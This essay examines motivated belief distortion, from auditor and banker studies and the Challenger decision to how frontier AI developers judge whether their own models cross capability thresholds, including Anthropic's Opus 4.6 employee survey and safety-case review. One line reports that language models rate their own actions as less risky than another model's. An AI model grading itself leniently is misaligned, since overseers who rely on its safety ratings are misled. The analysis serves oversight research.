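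The switch does not seem to be the whole explanation either. Qiao's model applies the same distortion to everyone, and in the example, a distortion strong enough to make a best-fit updater switch would also move a Bayesian updater by about 13 points. The actual Bayesian updaters moved by only half a point on average. This suggests that best-fit updaters were more biased to begin with, in addition to reasoning in a way that could amplify the bias.

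The students had no harm to excuse, because an X hurt nobody. In this respect, the result resembles Mayraz's result with Farmers and Bakers more than the result with the Berlin investors, whose optimism almost disappeared when nobody else could lose. The average effect was small, but the reward was also small.

Other experiments that Qiao reviews had mixed results on when people interpret evidence conveniently. Barron (2021) also made one outcome pay more than another and found that people updated approximately as Bayes' rule requires. Drobner (2022) found that people updated optimistically when they did not expect to learn the truth soon, but neutrally when they expected to learn it immediately. This fits the prediction that distortion should be smaller when people would soon face the consequences of an error.

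In Hu and Papadokonstantaki (2025), participants received feedback relevant to their self-image. They treated good and bad news most differently when they knew how accurate the feedback was, and treated them alike when its accuracy was ambiguous. This result is harder to reconcile with the models, because if ambiguity always made distortion easier, the difference should have been larger when accuracy was ambiguous.

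### Remembering good news for longer

A warning that someone accepts at first may not affect a decision months later. In Florian Zimmermann's *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs* (2020), participants took an intelligence test and then learned whether they had done better or worse than several other people in their group. Some reported their beliefs about their performance soon afterwards, and others a month later.

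Both good and bad news affected participants' beliefs soon after the feedback. A month later, the effect of good news remained but the effect of bad news had faded. Participants also recalled bad news less accurately. The experiment measured both beliefs and memory, whereas the studies of willful ignorance measured only choices.

If participants had simply forgotten their feedback, the effect of good news should have faded too. But a participant who already thought he was clever might have filled a gap in his memory by assuming the feedback had been good. This would produce a similar pattern even if he did not want to forget anything.

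Zimmermann also found that paying people for accurate beliefs reduced the bias. This suggests that participants did not always forget the bad news, and could use it better when they had a reason to try. Students in the café experiment also misremembered their earlier worry, though ordinary forgetting could explain much of that.

Feedback on intelligence directly affects people's self-image, and nobody in Zimmermann's experiment had to decide whether to protect someone else from a danger. A technical warning that isn't about the manager herself might fade less than such feedback, but it might fade more if she has since approved the launch, because it would then reflect badly on her decision.

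The delay also matters for interpreting the null results. Stoetzer and Zimmermann asked about climate scientists in the same survey where participants decided whether to keep the donation, and Pace and colleagues asked for estimates within about a minute of showing the numbers. These experiments are evidence against an immediate shift in beliefs, but they could not detect one that develops over several weeks as people forget what they would rather not know.

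## Professionals and firms that gain from a favourable finding

Unlike the participants in most laboratory experiments, professionals know the subject, many answer to a professional body, and they can often see how their earlier judgements turned out. In a firm, colleagues may also notice their mistakes. But experts can also think of more arguments for a convenient conclusion, and their colleagues often share their stake in it. Studies of auditors, bankers and shop managers suggest that biased judgement can persist despite expertise and feedback, although none isolates the effect of a costly precaution.

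### Auditors and advisers

Auditors check whether a company's accounts follow the accounting rules, and that company usually pays them. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, proposed a theory of "moral seduction", which holds that professionals are often unaware of how much conflicts of interest like this one have compromised them.

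Three of these researchers later tested the effect on working auditors. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors from one of the four largest US accounting firms five cases in which the rules had no clear answer. In one, a sports retailer had counted all its membership fees, including those for lifetime membership, as income for the current year. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them as its external auditor, and the other half read that they were working for an outside investor.

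Auditors working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor. The company's auditors also suggested somewhat more favourable figures of their own, but this difference was not statistically significant. Neither age nor years of experience affected the answers.

The clients were hypothetical, and nobody earned anything for accuracy. The company's auditors may also have had the same view of the accounts as the investor's auditors, but decided to give their client the benefit of the doubt. In some of the cases, the instructions asked only the investor's auditors for an objective appraisal, which could have made them stricter. On the other hand, the consent form told everyone that the study concerned auditor independence and bias, and the participants had recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after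 a conviction for obstructing justice. Both facts probably made them more careful than usual.

Moore and colleagues then ran two experiments that paid for accuracy, with members of the public and students instead of auditors. In each experiment, 112 people worked in groups of four, made up of a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. All four read the same information about a company for sale. The agents advised their side on the price and then privately told the experimenter what they thought the company was worth. Agents earned an extra $3 if their private valuation was within $3 million of an expert panel's, which was $14 million.

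In the first of these experiments, sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. This $7.8 million gap was slightly larger than the gaps of about $7 million in the advice they had given openly. Paying for accuracy did not remove the bias. It may have reduced it, but there was no unpaid group for comparison. In the second experiment, with the same payment for accuracy, the private gap was $5.2 million.

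The agents knew that their role had influenced them but underestimated how much. In the first experiment, buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their valuations by $0.13 million on average, but their valuations were $4.2 million below the experts'. An adviser who sincerely tries to correct for her own bias may therefore correct too little.

These results are harder to connect to the cost of a precaution. Some agents received a fixed $9, some earned more if their side got a better price, and some could receive up to $10 from a satisfied client. The bias did not depend significantly on the payment arrangement, and it appeared even among agents on the fixed fee, who gained nothing from a price that suited their side. The experiment had only about nine agents for each combination of role and payment, so it could have missed a moderate effect of money. But taking a side seems to have been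 enough to produce a bias, possibly through the selective attention that Mayraz suspected in the bargaining experiments.

The agents may also have wanted to stay consistent with the advice they had just given. Moore and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that working professionals would feel the same pressure. They conclude that removing partisan allegiances may be the only complete remedy, which is an argument for changing who pays auditors.

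### Bankers who bought houses

Strategic misreporting is hard to rule out when professionals know that others will read their estimates. One solution is to look at what they do with their own money. If the bicycle manager tells her board that the batteries are safe but privately thinks they may catch fire, she will probably not give one of the bicycles to her son.

Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, applied this idea to the people who packaged American home loans into securities before the 2007–2008 financial crisis. Many people later suspected that these bankers knew house prices would collapse and sold the securities anyway. Cheng and colleagues took 400 mid-level managers from the attendance list of a 2006 industry conference and used public records to trace every home they had bought or sold. For comparison, they did the same for 400 financial analysts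 who covered other industries and 400 lawyers who did not specialise in property.

Managers who foresaw a crash should have sold homes during the boom years of 2004 to 2006, or at least avoided buying more. The managers did not sell more often than the analysts or lawyers. In 2005, managers who already owned a home made about 12 purchases of second or more expensive homes per 100 owners, compared with 7 among the analysts and 8 among the lawyers. Only the difference from the analysts was statistically significant.

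All three groups would have done better between 2000 and 2010 if they had kept the homes they started with. Cheng and colleagues estimate that trading reduced the managers' returns by 2.7 percentage points more than the analysts'.

These losses are evidence against strategic misreporting because a liar gains nothing by acting on his own lie in private. A banker who expected a crash could have reassured his clients without buying a second home, since he had no need to impress anyone with the purchase and would bear the loss himself.

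However, people also buy homes to live in, and the managers' incomes had risen sharply. Cheng and colleagues therefore focused on purchases of second homes and moves to more expensive homes. They also checked whether the managers spent less relative to their incomes than the other groups, as people should if they expect their bonuses to end, and found no clear sign of this. Some managers may have protected themselves through other investments, which the researchers could not see, though betting against house prices was difficult and expensive.

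The average is also consistent with some managers having known a great deal. Lawsuits later uncovered emails in which people who issued these securities called them garbage. A banker could have thought a particular bundle of loans was terrible without expecting house prices to fall nationwide, in which case his own home purchases would reveal little about his opinion of the loans.

Evidence that the managers were sincere does not explain why they were wrong. Optimists may have been more likely to choose this work, and Cheng and colleagues accept that even someone who used all the available information rationally might not have recognised the bubble. A preliminary 2012 draft, also titled *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, reported that property lawyers did better with their own homes than the managers did. If that result is sound, informed outsiders judged the market better, but the published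 paper compares the managers with lawyers from other fields.

Within the industry, managers whose firms issued the securities lost 6 percentage points more from trading their homes than managers whose firms bought them. Issuers had a reason to want the market to continue, and we would expect this result if that motive had distorted their managers' beliefs. We would also expect it if the most optimistic people had gone to work for issuers.

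### Feedback that does not correct the error

Shop managers who are ranked every quarter have many more chances to learn from their mistakes than a banker, who may see only one housing crash in a career. In *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory*, Huffman, Raymond and Shvets (2022) studied a chain of food and drink shops that ranks its managers this often and pays them bonuses according to their rank, typically about 22% of base salary. Each manager receives the full ranking and discusses it with a superior.

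Late in 2015, Huffman and colleagues asked managers to predict which fifth of the next ranking they would be in, and offered about $22 for a correct answer. Of the 212 managers whose predictions could be checked, 47% did worse than they had predicted and 17% did better. Bad luck could explain some of this, so the researchers also calculated what each manager should have expected from past rankings. Among the 77 managers with a long enough record, 48% had predicted a higher fifth than their record implied, and 21% a lower one.

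Experience did not help much. Managers with at least two years in the job predicted the correct quintile 35% of the time, compared with 36% for newer managers.

Managers' memories may partly explain their overconfidence. The researchers offered managers $1.50 if they could recall, to within ten places, their rank in an earlier quarter, which they had learned about two months before. The best performers remembered it accurately, while the others made larger errors, mostly in their own favour. Managers who remembered doing better than they had were also more likely to be overconfident about the next ranking. The Conversation's *Why are investors so cocky?* describes a similar result among about 900 investors, who remembered their past investments as better than they had been.

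The study shows that biased recall, which Florian Zimmermann had found in the laboratory, also occurs in a workplace where managers are paid by results. But confident managers may simply have filled gaps in their memory with good results, a weakness the study shares with his experiment. The study also did not vary the managers' stake in the belief, which concerned their own ability rather than a danger to others. Overconfident managers performed no worse than the rest, so the mistake may have done them little harm, and the models predict the most distortion when that is the case.

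### The Challenger estimates

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. The rubber O-rings that were supposed to seal the joint work less well in the cold.

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident. In an appendix to its report, he recorded NASA estimates of the chance that a flight would end in the loss of the shuttle and its crew, which ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The higher estimates came from working engineers and the very low ones from management. Feynman pointed out that, at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

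The shuttle flew 135 times, and two flights ended in the loss of the vehicle and crew. At a risk of 1 in 100 per flight, one or two losses would be unsurprising. At 1 in 100,000, the chance of even one loss in 135 flights would be about 0.14%. The engineers' estimate was therefore much closer to the actual loss rate, although NASA changed the shuttle after the first accident, so the risk was not the same on every flight.

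Managers would have had to answer for a delay to the programme, so motivated belief distortion would predict the gap between their estimates and the engineers'. But the two groups also differed in their training, their knowledge of the hardware and the people they had to satisfy. Feynman offered two explanations. Managers may have wanted to reassure the government so that it would keep paying for the programme, which would be strategic misreporting. Or they may have sincerely believed their figure, in which case communication between them and their engineers had been extraordinarily poor. Feynman collected the estimates after the accident, which may have made some engineers more pessimistic.

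The discussion on the evening before the launch is a closer comparison, because it involved one person in two roles. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature on the coldest previous flight. The forecast was much colder. NASA officials objected, and the company's managers conferred privately. One of them told the vice-president for engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The vice-president then supported the launch, and the company withdrew its advice.

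His evidence had not changed in those few minutes, so better information cannot explain why he changed his recommendation. But his estimate of the danger may not have changed either, and he may have become willing to accept more risk to satisfy an important customer.

The evidence was also open to interpretation. During the discussion, people compared the flights with O-ring damage, one of which had taken place on a warm day. The pattern is clearer across all the flights. The commission found damage on all four flights with joint temperatures of 63°F (17°C) or below, but on only three of the twenty warmer ones. The engineers who opposed the launch had not presented the data this way either, which suggests that the error was honest as well as convenient.

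### Gradually accepted deviations

The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave a different account in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She argued that NASA and its contractor mostly followed their own rules and did not knowingly gamble with the crew's lives. Over several years, they had come to accept damage that the original design did not allow for, a process she called the normalisation of deviance.

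Engineers found unexpected damage to a seal after a flight. They investigated, concluded that the joint still had a margin of safety, and formally classified the risk as acceptable. When a later flight came back with similar or slightly worse damage, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted rather than with the original design, so no one ever had to take a large step. Feynman described one result. On an earlier flight, hot gas had eroded an O-ring a third of the way through, and officials described this as a safety factor of three, although the design did not allow for any erosion.

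When a shuttle returns safely with a damaged seal, that is some evidence that the damage is tolerable, just as earlier voyages were some evidence that Clifford's shipowner had a seaworthy ship. Suppose engineers think it equally likely that a damaged seal destroys the shuttle on 10% of flights or on 1%. Ten safe flights with damaged seals should lower the probability of the 10% risk from 50% to about 28%. An engineer who treats those flights as proof of safety greatly overestimates how much they show, but he might make that mistake without any wish to avoid a delay.

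Vaughan's account explains why engineers had also approved earlier flights with damaged seals, which the simple contrast between managers and engineers does not. It is also compatible with a motive, because the expense of grounding the shuttle may have made each reassuring interpretation more attractive. Vaughan thought schedule pressure mattered, but as part of a culture that people took for granted rather than a calculation each of them made. To separate the two explanations, we would need to know whether the same engineers would have accepted the same damage if a delay had cost nothing.

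Investigators described a similar history after the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003. Their report compared NASA's engineering experience to an "elastic waistband" that stretched to hold larger and larger deviations. Bénabou and Tirole quote this comparison as an example of organisational denial, but Vaughan helped to write that part of the report, so the passage can support either account.

### When denial spreads through a group

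An individual's motive for denial does not explain why colleagues fail to correct her. Roland Bénabou's *Groupthink* (2013) models how people in a group could make denial more or less attractive to each other. People in the model have an anticipatory motive, meaning that they enjoy expecting a good future, so denial gives them hope but leads to worse decisions.

As a simplified example with made-up numbers, suppose seven department heads at the bicycle firm own shares they can't sell. They receive a credible, correct warning that the batteries are faulty. Each can accept the warning and stop spending money on the launch, or deny the problem and keep spending.

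A head who is in denial expects to gain 4 from the launch. Feelings about the future count half as much as the outcome itself, so her hope is worth 2 to her. But she will eventually lose 3 by carrying on. She will also lose 1 for each colleague who carries on, whatever she believes, because the recall will be larger and the firm closer to bankruptcy. If she faces the facts, she can foresee these losses, and her dread counts half as much as the losses themselves.

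| Colleagues in denial | Her total if she faces the facts | Her total if she denies them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 − 3 = −1 |
| Two | −1 − 2 = −3 | 2 − 3 − 2 = −3 |
| All six | −3 − 6 = −9 | 2 − 3 − 6 = −7 |

If a group member's colleagues are realistic, she is better off being realistic too. If three or more of them are in denial, the truth has become so unpleasant that she is better off denying it. The group can therefore remain in either state, even though everyone ends up with 0 if all seven face the facts and with −7 if all seven deny them.

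The result is different when persistence helps other people. Suppose that seven volunteers learn that their fundraising appeal is going badly. Carrying on leaves a volunteer 1.25 worse off on balance, but makes each of the others 0.5 better off. Hope is again worth 2 to someone in denial. If everybody else gives up, denial is worthwhile, because 2 is more than 1.25. If all six colleagues carry on, a realist expects to gain 3 from their efforts, and looking forward to that is worth 1.5 to her. Denial would improve her mood by only another 0.5, which is less than the 1.25 she would lose by carrying on, so she prefers to face the facts. The group settles with three or four of its seven members in denial.

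Bénabou and Tirole note the perverse implication that denial is contagious when it harms the group, but not when it helps. They report that harmful denial is more likely when members share the same fate and can't easily escape the effects of their colleagues' mistakes. Staff at a start-up, including an AI developer, are in this position if most of their wealth is in shares they can't sell. In a hierarchy, denial also tends to spread downwards, because people depend most on the decisions of those above them.

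Another condition is that the bad outcome is rare but very severe. Rarity matters because people may know that they tend to ignore warnings. If projects fail half the time, someone who knows she ignores every warning should not feel reassured when she can't recall one. If they fail one time in twenty, she can still put the chance of success at 95%, so knowing that she ignores warnings does little to reduce her hope.

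In the model, denial spreads only when colleagues' mistakes hurt the person deciding what to believe. If a battery fire would injure customers but leave the firm and its managers unharmed, colleagues' denial would not add to a manager's dread, so it would not push her towards denial in this way. She might still copy her colleagues for other reasons, such as trusting their judgement.

Direct evidence for the model is scarce. The model allows similar firms to end up with opposite beliefs, so finding one realistic firm and one deluded firm is a weak test of it. The housing study provides a hint of support. Managers at the firms whose shares fell furthest in the crisis, including Lehman Brothers and Countrywide, lost 6.7 percentage points more from trading their own homes than managers at the firms that did best. This is consistent with colleagues sharing a delusion, but those firms may have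 hired more optimists in the first place, and managers who lost their jobs may have had to sell at a bad time.

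## Where judgement enters a developer's assessment of its own model

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, test their own models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. Many have published safety frameworks with capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer says it needs stronger safeguards. If a developer finds that its new model has reached a threshold, it has to pay for those safeguards. Its position is much like the bicycle manager's, except that it also chose the threshold and the tests.

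### What an unfavourable finding costs

Building and checking new safeguards takes time. The model earns nothing until its release, and competitors may overtake the developer in the meantime. The developer may also have to restrict who can use the model or filter its answers, which makes the model less useful to customers. The developer may need better security too, because anyone who steals the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, can run it without the safeguards.

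*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes why Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a major revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Under the old policy, reaching a higher threshold could require very expensive safeguards or even a pause in development. Anthropic argued that this gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, and that less responsible companies could take the lead if it slowed down alone. The revision dropped the commitment to pause and turned the most demanding security standards into recommendations for the whole industry.

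This incentive could lead to strategic misreporting as easily as to motivated belief distortion, since staff might know that a model had reached a threshold and delay reporting it. If the commitment is weakened so that reaching a threshold triggers fewer safeguards, a developer has less reason to avoid finding that its model has reached one, but people are also less protected when it does.

Competition could also make companies take more risk without making them underrate the danger. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between safety and speed in a race to build artificial general intelligence. If there are more than a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though the expected value of succeeding is negative.

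### An experiment on falling behind

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants online and had each play a company in a technology race. Each round, both players chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

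A winner could lose everything earned in the race. The chance was the proportion of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by their group's maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. In the 60% group, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

The main analysis covered 338 participants. From the second round on, they chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that their choices in a separate gambling task would predict how they played. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers added the 10% group later, and its participants came from a different mix of countries, so the lower risk may not be the only reason they chose Unsafe more often.

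The finding about falling behind comes from unplanned analyses. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe next were about a third higher for each step they were behind. This result was barely significant (*p* = 0.048), and not significant when the analysis left out first-round choices (*p* = 0.113). The estimates did not show the same pattern after a player had just chosen Unsafe. The opponent's last move was a more reliable predictor, since the odds of choosing Unsafe were more than twice as high after the opponent had done so. But each move also depended on everything earlier in the race, so these associations do not establish what caused players' choices.

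The experiment measured players' choices, not their beliefs about danger. Players could see their current risk on the screen, so there was little room to distort it, and the researchers did not ask them to estimate it. Someone who understood the risk perfectly could still have good reason to choose Unsafe. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the opponent always chooses Safe. A player who does the same ties and earns 59 points. A player who chooses Unsafe once wins with 110.4 points and, even with a maximum risk of 90%, has a 10% chance of losing them, so she earns about 99 points on average.

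Falling behind may therefore make people accept a risk they would otherwise refuse, but the experiment provides no evidence that it makes them think the risk is smaller.

### How product developers rank risks

For *The Perils of Agency* (2026), Lee, He and colleagues interviewed 35 developers at IBM about the risks of their own products. All were building AI agents, systems that use tools and take several steps by themselves towards a goal. Before the interview, the developers rated how relevant various risks were to their product. They then ranked five of the relevant ones and explained the order. They also mapped the causes and consequences of one risk their team had tried to reduce, along with the controls they had used.

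Developers prioritised risks that threatened the product's success, such as poor performance, failures in use and lost customers. They were less motivated to address wider harms such as job displacement and loss of users' privacy, although some prioritised preventing leaks of personal data because clients worried about them.

Many described precautions as burdensome. Twenty-two mentioned the engineering work, 12 the effect on the agent's performance, 10 competing business priorities and nine time pressure. Fifteen described some risks as outside their responsibility or belonging to another team's component.

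People can give all of these reasons for neglecting a risk while judging its size correctly. Developers also tended to rank a risk higher when nobody fully understood how to reduce it, and lower when the solution looked easy. We might expect the opposite if the simplest version of the claim about mitigation costs were true and developers played down whatever was hard to fix. However, ranking a risk highly in an interview did not commit anyone to paying for a solution.

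Distorted beliefs could more plausibly have affected developers' confidence in their own systems. Fourteen of them considered how robust their system was when ranking a risk, and they tended to give a risk less priority if they trusted the system to withstand it. That trust may have been justified, but Lee and colleagues did not compare it with how well the systems worked. All the developers came from one company, and none had to decide whether a frontier model had reached a capability threshold.

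### Deciding what counts as dangerous

An assessment of a frontier model leaves more room for interpretation than the race experiment did. According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), staff start by considering who might misuse a model, what those people would want and how the model could help them. The staff then set capability thresholds and design tests to measure whether a model is approaching them.

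Developers decide which threats to include in an assessment and how much ability is too much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises a framework in which safeguards depend on whether a model can reason in ways people cannot monitor, but which does not specify what would count as being able to do so. The review also found no numerical standards for the safeguards required when a model is released.

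Developers can also change a threshold. Anthropic's next threshold for AI research used to be the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. In 2026 it replaced this with the ability to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic had previously used the new standard for a higher threshold.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, accepts in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it is fair to worry that vague and flexible policies leave room for motivated reasoning. He counters that AI changes quickly, so a rigid rule may turn out to be bad.

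The auditors in Moore and colleagues' study had similar discretion because the accounting rules gave no clear answer, and those working for the company approved its accounts more often. But they had already seen the accounts, while a developer often sets a threshold before testing the model. A developer may also raise a threshold because it is willing to accept more risk, even if its estimate of the danger has not changed.

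### Choosing tests and deciding when to stop

Developers cannot test a model by letting someone build a weapon with it, so they use safer stand-ins called proxy tasks. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) warn that developers may choose proxy tasks that are less likely to reveal a dangerous ability. For example, a model might fail an unusually difficult task and still be able to help with a real attack. They also describe a circular argument in which a developer cites a test as evidence that a model lacks an ability, although the test's designers had assumed that the model lacked it.

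Leaving out an informative test resembles the willful ignorance of the dictators who did not click to find out how their choice would affect the other player. But clicking was free and would have shown them exactly what the effect was. A good test of a dangerous ability may take months and still be inconclusive, so a developer can reasonably decide not to run it.

The developer also has to decide how much effort to put into capability elicitation, which means bringing out the most that a model can do in testing. Better instructions, more tools or further training may reveal abilities that a first attempt missed. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, the validity of the tests depends on sufficient elicitation, but a developer can always try something else.

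A biased team might stop checking after a reassuring result but continue after an alarming one. The women who drank a lot of caffeine may have applied a similar double standard by examining the unwelcome article more critically, but they were judging a finished article, not deciding how long to investigate. A team might also stop because it has run out of time or money, whatever the result.

Poor elicitation makes a clean test result less informative. Suppose a team puts the chance of a dangerous ability at 20%, and its tests never give a false alarm. If thorough elicitation would reveal the ability 90% of the time, a clean result should lower the estimate to about 2%. If the team's actual effort would reveal it only half the time, the estimate should fall only to about 11%. A team that overrates its thoroughness would therefore be much too confident that the model is safe.

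### Reading a result near the limit

Some results do not clearly show whether a model has reached a threshold. A model may score high because it has a dangerous ability or because it saw the answers in training, and it may score low because it lacks the ability or because the team tested it badly. Assessors can then choose the more convenient explanation, as some of Qiao's students may have done with the two carts.

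The Berlin investors became more optimistic mainly when the red and blue dots were nearly balanced, which suggests that the risk of bias is greatest near a threshold. But the investors had only eight seconds to look at the dots, while assessors can take weeks, consult colleagues and collect more evidence. Some of those colleagues, however, may have the same stake in the answer.

The safety framework can also make uncertainty count against release. It can require stronger safeguards unless the developer can make a rule-out argument, which is a case that the model has not reached a capability threshold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes developers who added safeguards in 2025 without definitive evidence that their models had reached a threshold. Even under such a rule, the developer has to decide when the evidence is strong enough to rule out a capability.

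Developers also use language models as graders. *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer* reports that models rate an action as less risky when it appears to be their own than when it appears to be another model's.

### Writing the safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Barrett and colleagues regard building one as an example of motivated reasoning. They worry that developers will try to show as convincingly as they can that their system is safe, rather than find out whether it is.

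They base this concern on general psychological research and did not study developers at work. Their paper puts the chance that evaluators may bias tasks under pressure at 66%, but that figure comes from 50 copies of a small language model playing different experts, so it is not evidence of how often real evaluators do this.

Slight overconfidence in each part of a safety case can add up to serious overconfidence in its conclusion, because many parts of the argument may all have to be true. Barrett and colleagues examined a fragment with seven components. If the components are independent, developers must be about 99.3% confident in each to be 95% confident in the conclusion (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). If they should be only 97% confident in each, they should be 81% confident in the conclusion. Overrating each component by little more than two percentage points would therefore reduce their doubt about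 the conclusion from 19% to 5%.

Barrett and colleagues propose adversarial review to counter this bias. The developer assembles a team with varied expertise. The team looks for weaknesses in its own argument, then colleagues who did not work on the case look for them, and then outside reviewers do. After each round, the team revises the case and records any doubts it cannot resolve.

Barrett and colleagues compare this to a trial with a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. Both may be biased, but in opposite directions, so their biases may at least partly cancel out.

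The experiment with buyers' and sellers' agents offers some support for the idea that opposing biases can offset each other, because the midpoint between the two groups' average private valuations was $13.7 million, close to the expert panel's $14 million. But a reviewer paid by the developer may share the team's interest in a release, so her bias may be weaker than theirs or in the same direction. The bargaining experiments suggest that opposing biases may also lead to deadlock.

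A participant acting as a seller's agent was also supposed to favour one side, whereas safety-case writers may see it as their job to find the truth and may be rewarded for reporting a problem.

### Approving the release

The people who approve a release can reasonably consider more than the chance of harm. Anthropic, for example, says its published Risk Reports will explain whether it believes a model's benefits justify its risks. An executive who approves a release because the benefits are large may still have estimated the danger accurately.

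Her estimate could still change if she wants a reason to approve. She may read a carefully qualified argument as a statement that the model is safe, especially if she has little technical background, as Barrett and colleagues expect of some executives. She may also exaggerate how dangerous the alternatives are. Williams and Freund argue that a policy allowing weaker safeguards when competitors have none could encourage a company to claim that its model adds little risk, even when it adds a lot.

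An executive usually knows what a delay would cost before she reads the safety case. She therefore resembles the advisers who learned about their commission early, whose recommendations were influenced more than those of advisers who learned later. But incentives can change a recommendation or a release decision without changing what the person making it believes.

### How small shifts can add up

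A small bias at each step could produce a large error at the end. Suppose that an unbiased assessment would put the chance that a model is dangerous at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and that bias at each of the five steps before approval reduces those odds by a fifth. The final estimate would be about 8%.

| Step | Odds of danger afterwards | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 0.250 | 20.0% |
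| Defining the threat and threshold | 0.200 | 16.7% |
| Choosing tests | 0.160 | 13.8% |
| Capability elicitation | 0.128 | 11.3% |
| Reading the results | 0.102 | 9.3% |
| Writing the safety case | 0.082 | 7.6% |

No single step changes the estimate by more than about 3 percentage points, and a reviewer who looked at only one step might consider it a reasonable judgement. But if the developer requires stronger safeguards whenever the risk is above 10%, the five steps together change its decision. The person who approves the release could apply the 10% rule honestly and still release a model that should have had stronger safeguards.

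These reductions are made up, and no study has measured the real ones. The calculation also assumes that nobody corrects an earlier error, but a careful reader of the results might notice that the tests were too difficult and allow for it.

The steps may also err in different directions. Testers may exaggerate a danger if people would blame them more for missing it than for raising a false alarm, and a developer may treat an unclear result as if the model had reached the threshold. If three steps each reduce the odds by a fifth and the other two each raise them by a quarter, the final estimate is 16.7%, the same as after a single biased step. The errors are more likely to accumulate if the same delay would hurt everyone involved.

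## What AI developers' risk reports and release decisions show

In February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, which was one of its capability thresholds. Its automated tests were no longer enough to decide this, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic published the results, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, then reviewed the finding with access to some unpublished evidence. This is probably the best-documented case of a developer assessing a model that was close to one of the developer's own capability thresholds.

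### The survey of 16 employees

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports the test results. On one set of research tasks, Opus 4.6 scored 0.612, and Anthropic needed a score below 0.6 to confidently rule out that the model had reached the threshold. On another task, it made a program run 427 times faster using an experimental scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. Its best result with the standard scaffold was a 190-fold speedup. Anthropic estimates that a human expert would need about 40 hours to achieve a 300-fold speedup. The model still fell short on a few tests, such as writing a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language, but most of the tests had become too easy to show that a model was below the threshold.

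Anthropic therefore asked 16 technical staff whether better scaffolding and tools could turn the model into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said it was already possible.

Anthropic then contacted the five who had not answered "unlikely". Several had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this one, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. According to Anthropic, all five either had been thinking of a different or easier threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. Anthropic reported the result as 0 out of 16.

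Checking a surprising answer is reasonable, but checking only the answers that point one way can bias the total, even if every correction is right. Suppose four of the 16 really think replacement is likely, and a quarter of each group answer wrongly because they misread the question. One of the four then says "unlikely" and three of the other twelve say "likely", making six "likely" answers in all. If the researchers recheck only those six, they correct three mistakes and end up with three instead of four, because they never recheck the person who wrongly said "unlikely".

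Anthropic had not decided in advance how many positive answers would mean the model had reached the threshold. It wrote only that it would expect many, across most or all parts of the company. Critics of its assessment of the previous model, Opus 4.5, had already objected to relying on what a majority of surveyed staff thought. If a quarter of the people who work with a model think it could replace a junior colleague, that is a serious reason to think it might. In the Opus 4.6 survey, almost a third of respondents gave that answer before the follow-up.

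Anthropic also used judgement in choosing participants. Earlier surveys had concentrated on heavy users, but this one included people from general research channels and infrastructure roles. Anthropic reasoned that heavy users might have work that is unusually easy to automate, but acknowledged that people who have used a model less also know less about what it can do.

Beyond the survey, staff described specific weaknesses, including difficulty revising plans and keeping track of large codebases. Anthropic also found many real research tasks that the model had failed but an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. Still, it called the case for its finding more tenuous than for any previous model, described its position as a "gray zone", and thought it highly probable that models in the near future could cross the threshold.

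### What a different answer would have cost

The motive in this case was weaker than it may seem, because the policy at the time required two safeguards for a model that reached the threshold, and Anthropic already had one of them, the required level of security, for Opus 4.6. The other was a written argument that the company had identified the main risks from a model pursuing harmful goals of its own and reduced them to an acceptable level.

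Anthropic prepared a report to that standard anyway. It had promised to do so for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, so that compliance would not depend on difficult and subjective judgements about capability. Finding that Opus 4.6 had reached the threshold would therefore have added little to the cost of safeguards. The claim about mitigation costs predicts little distortion in such a case.

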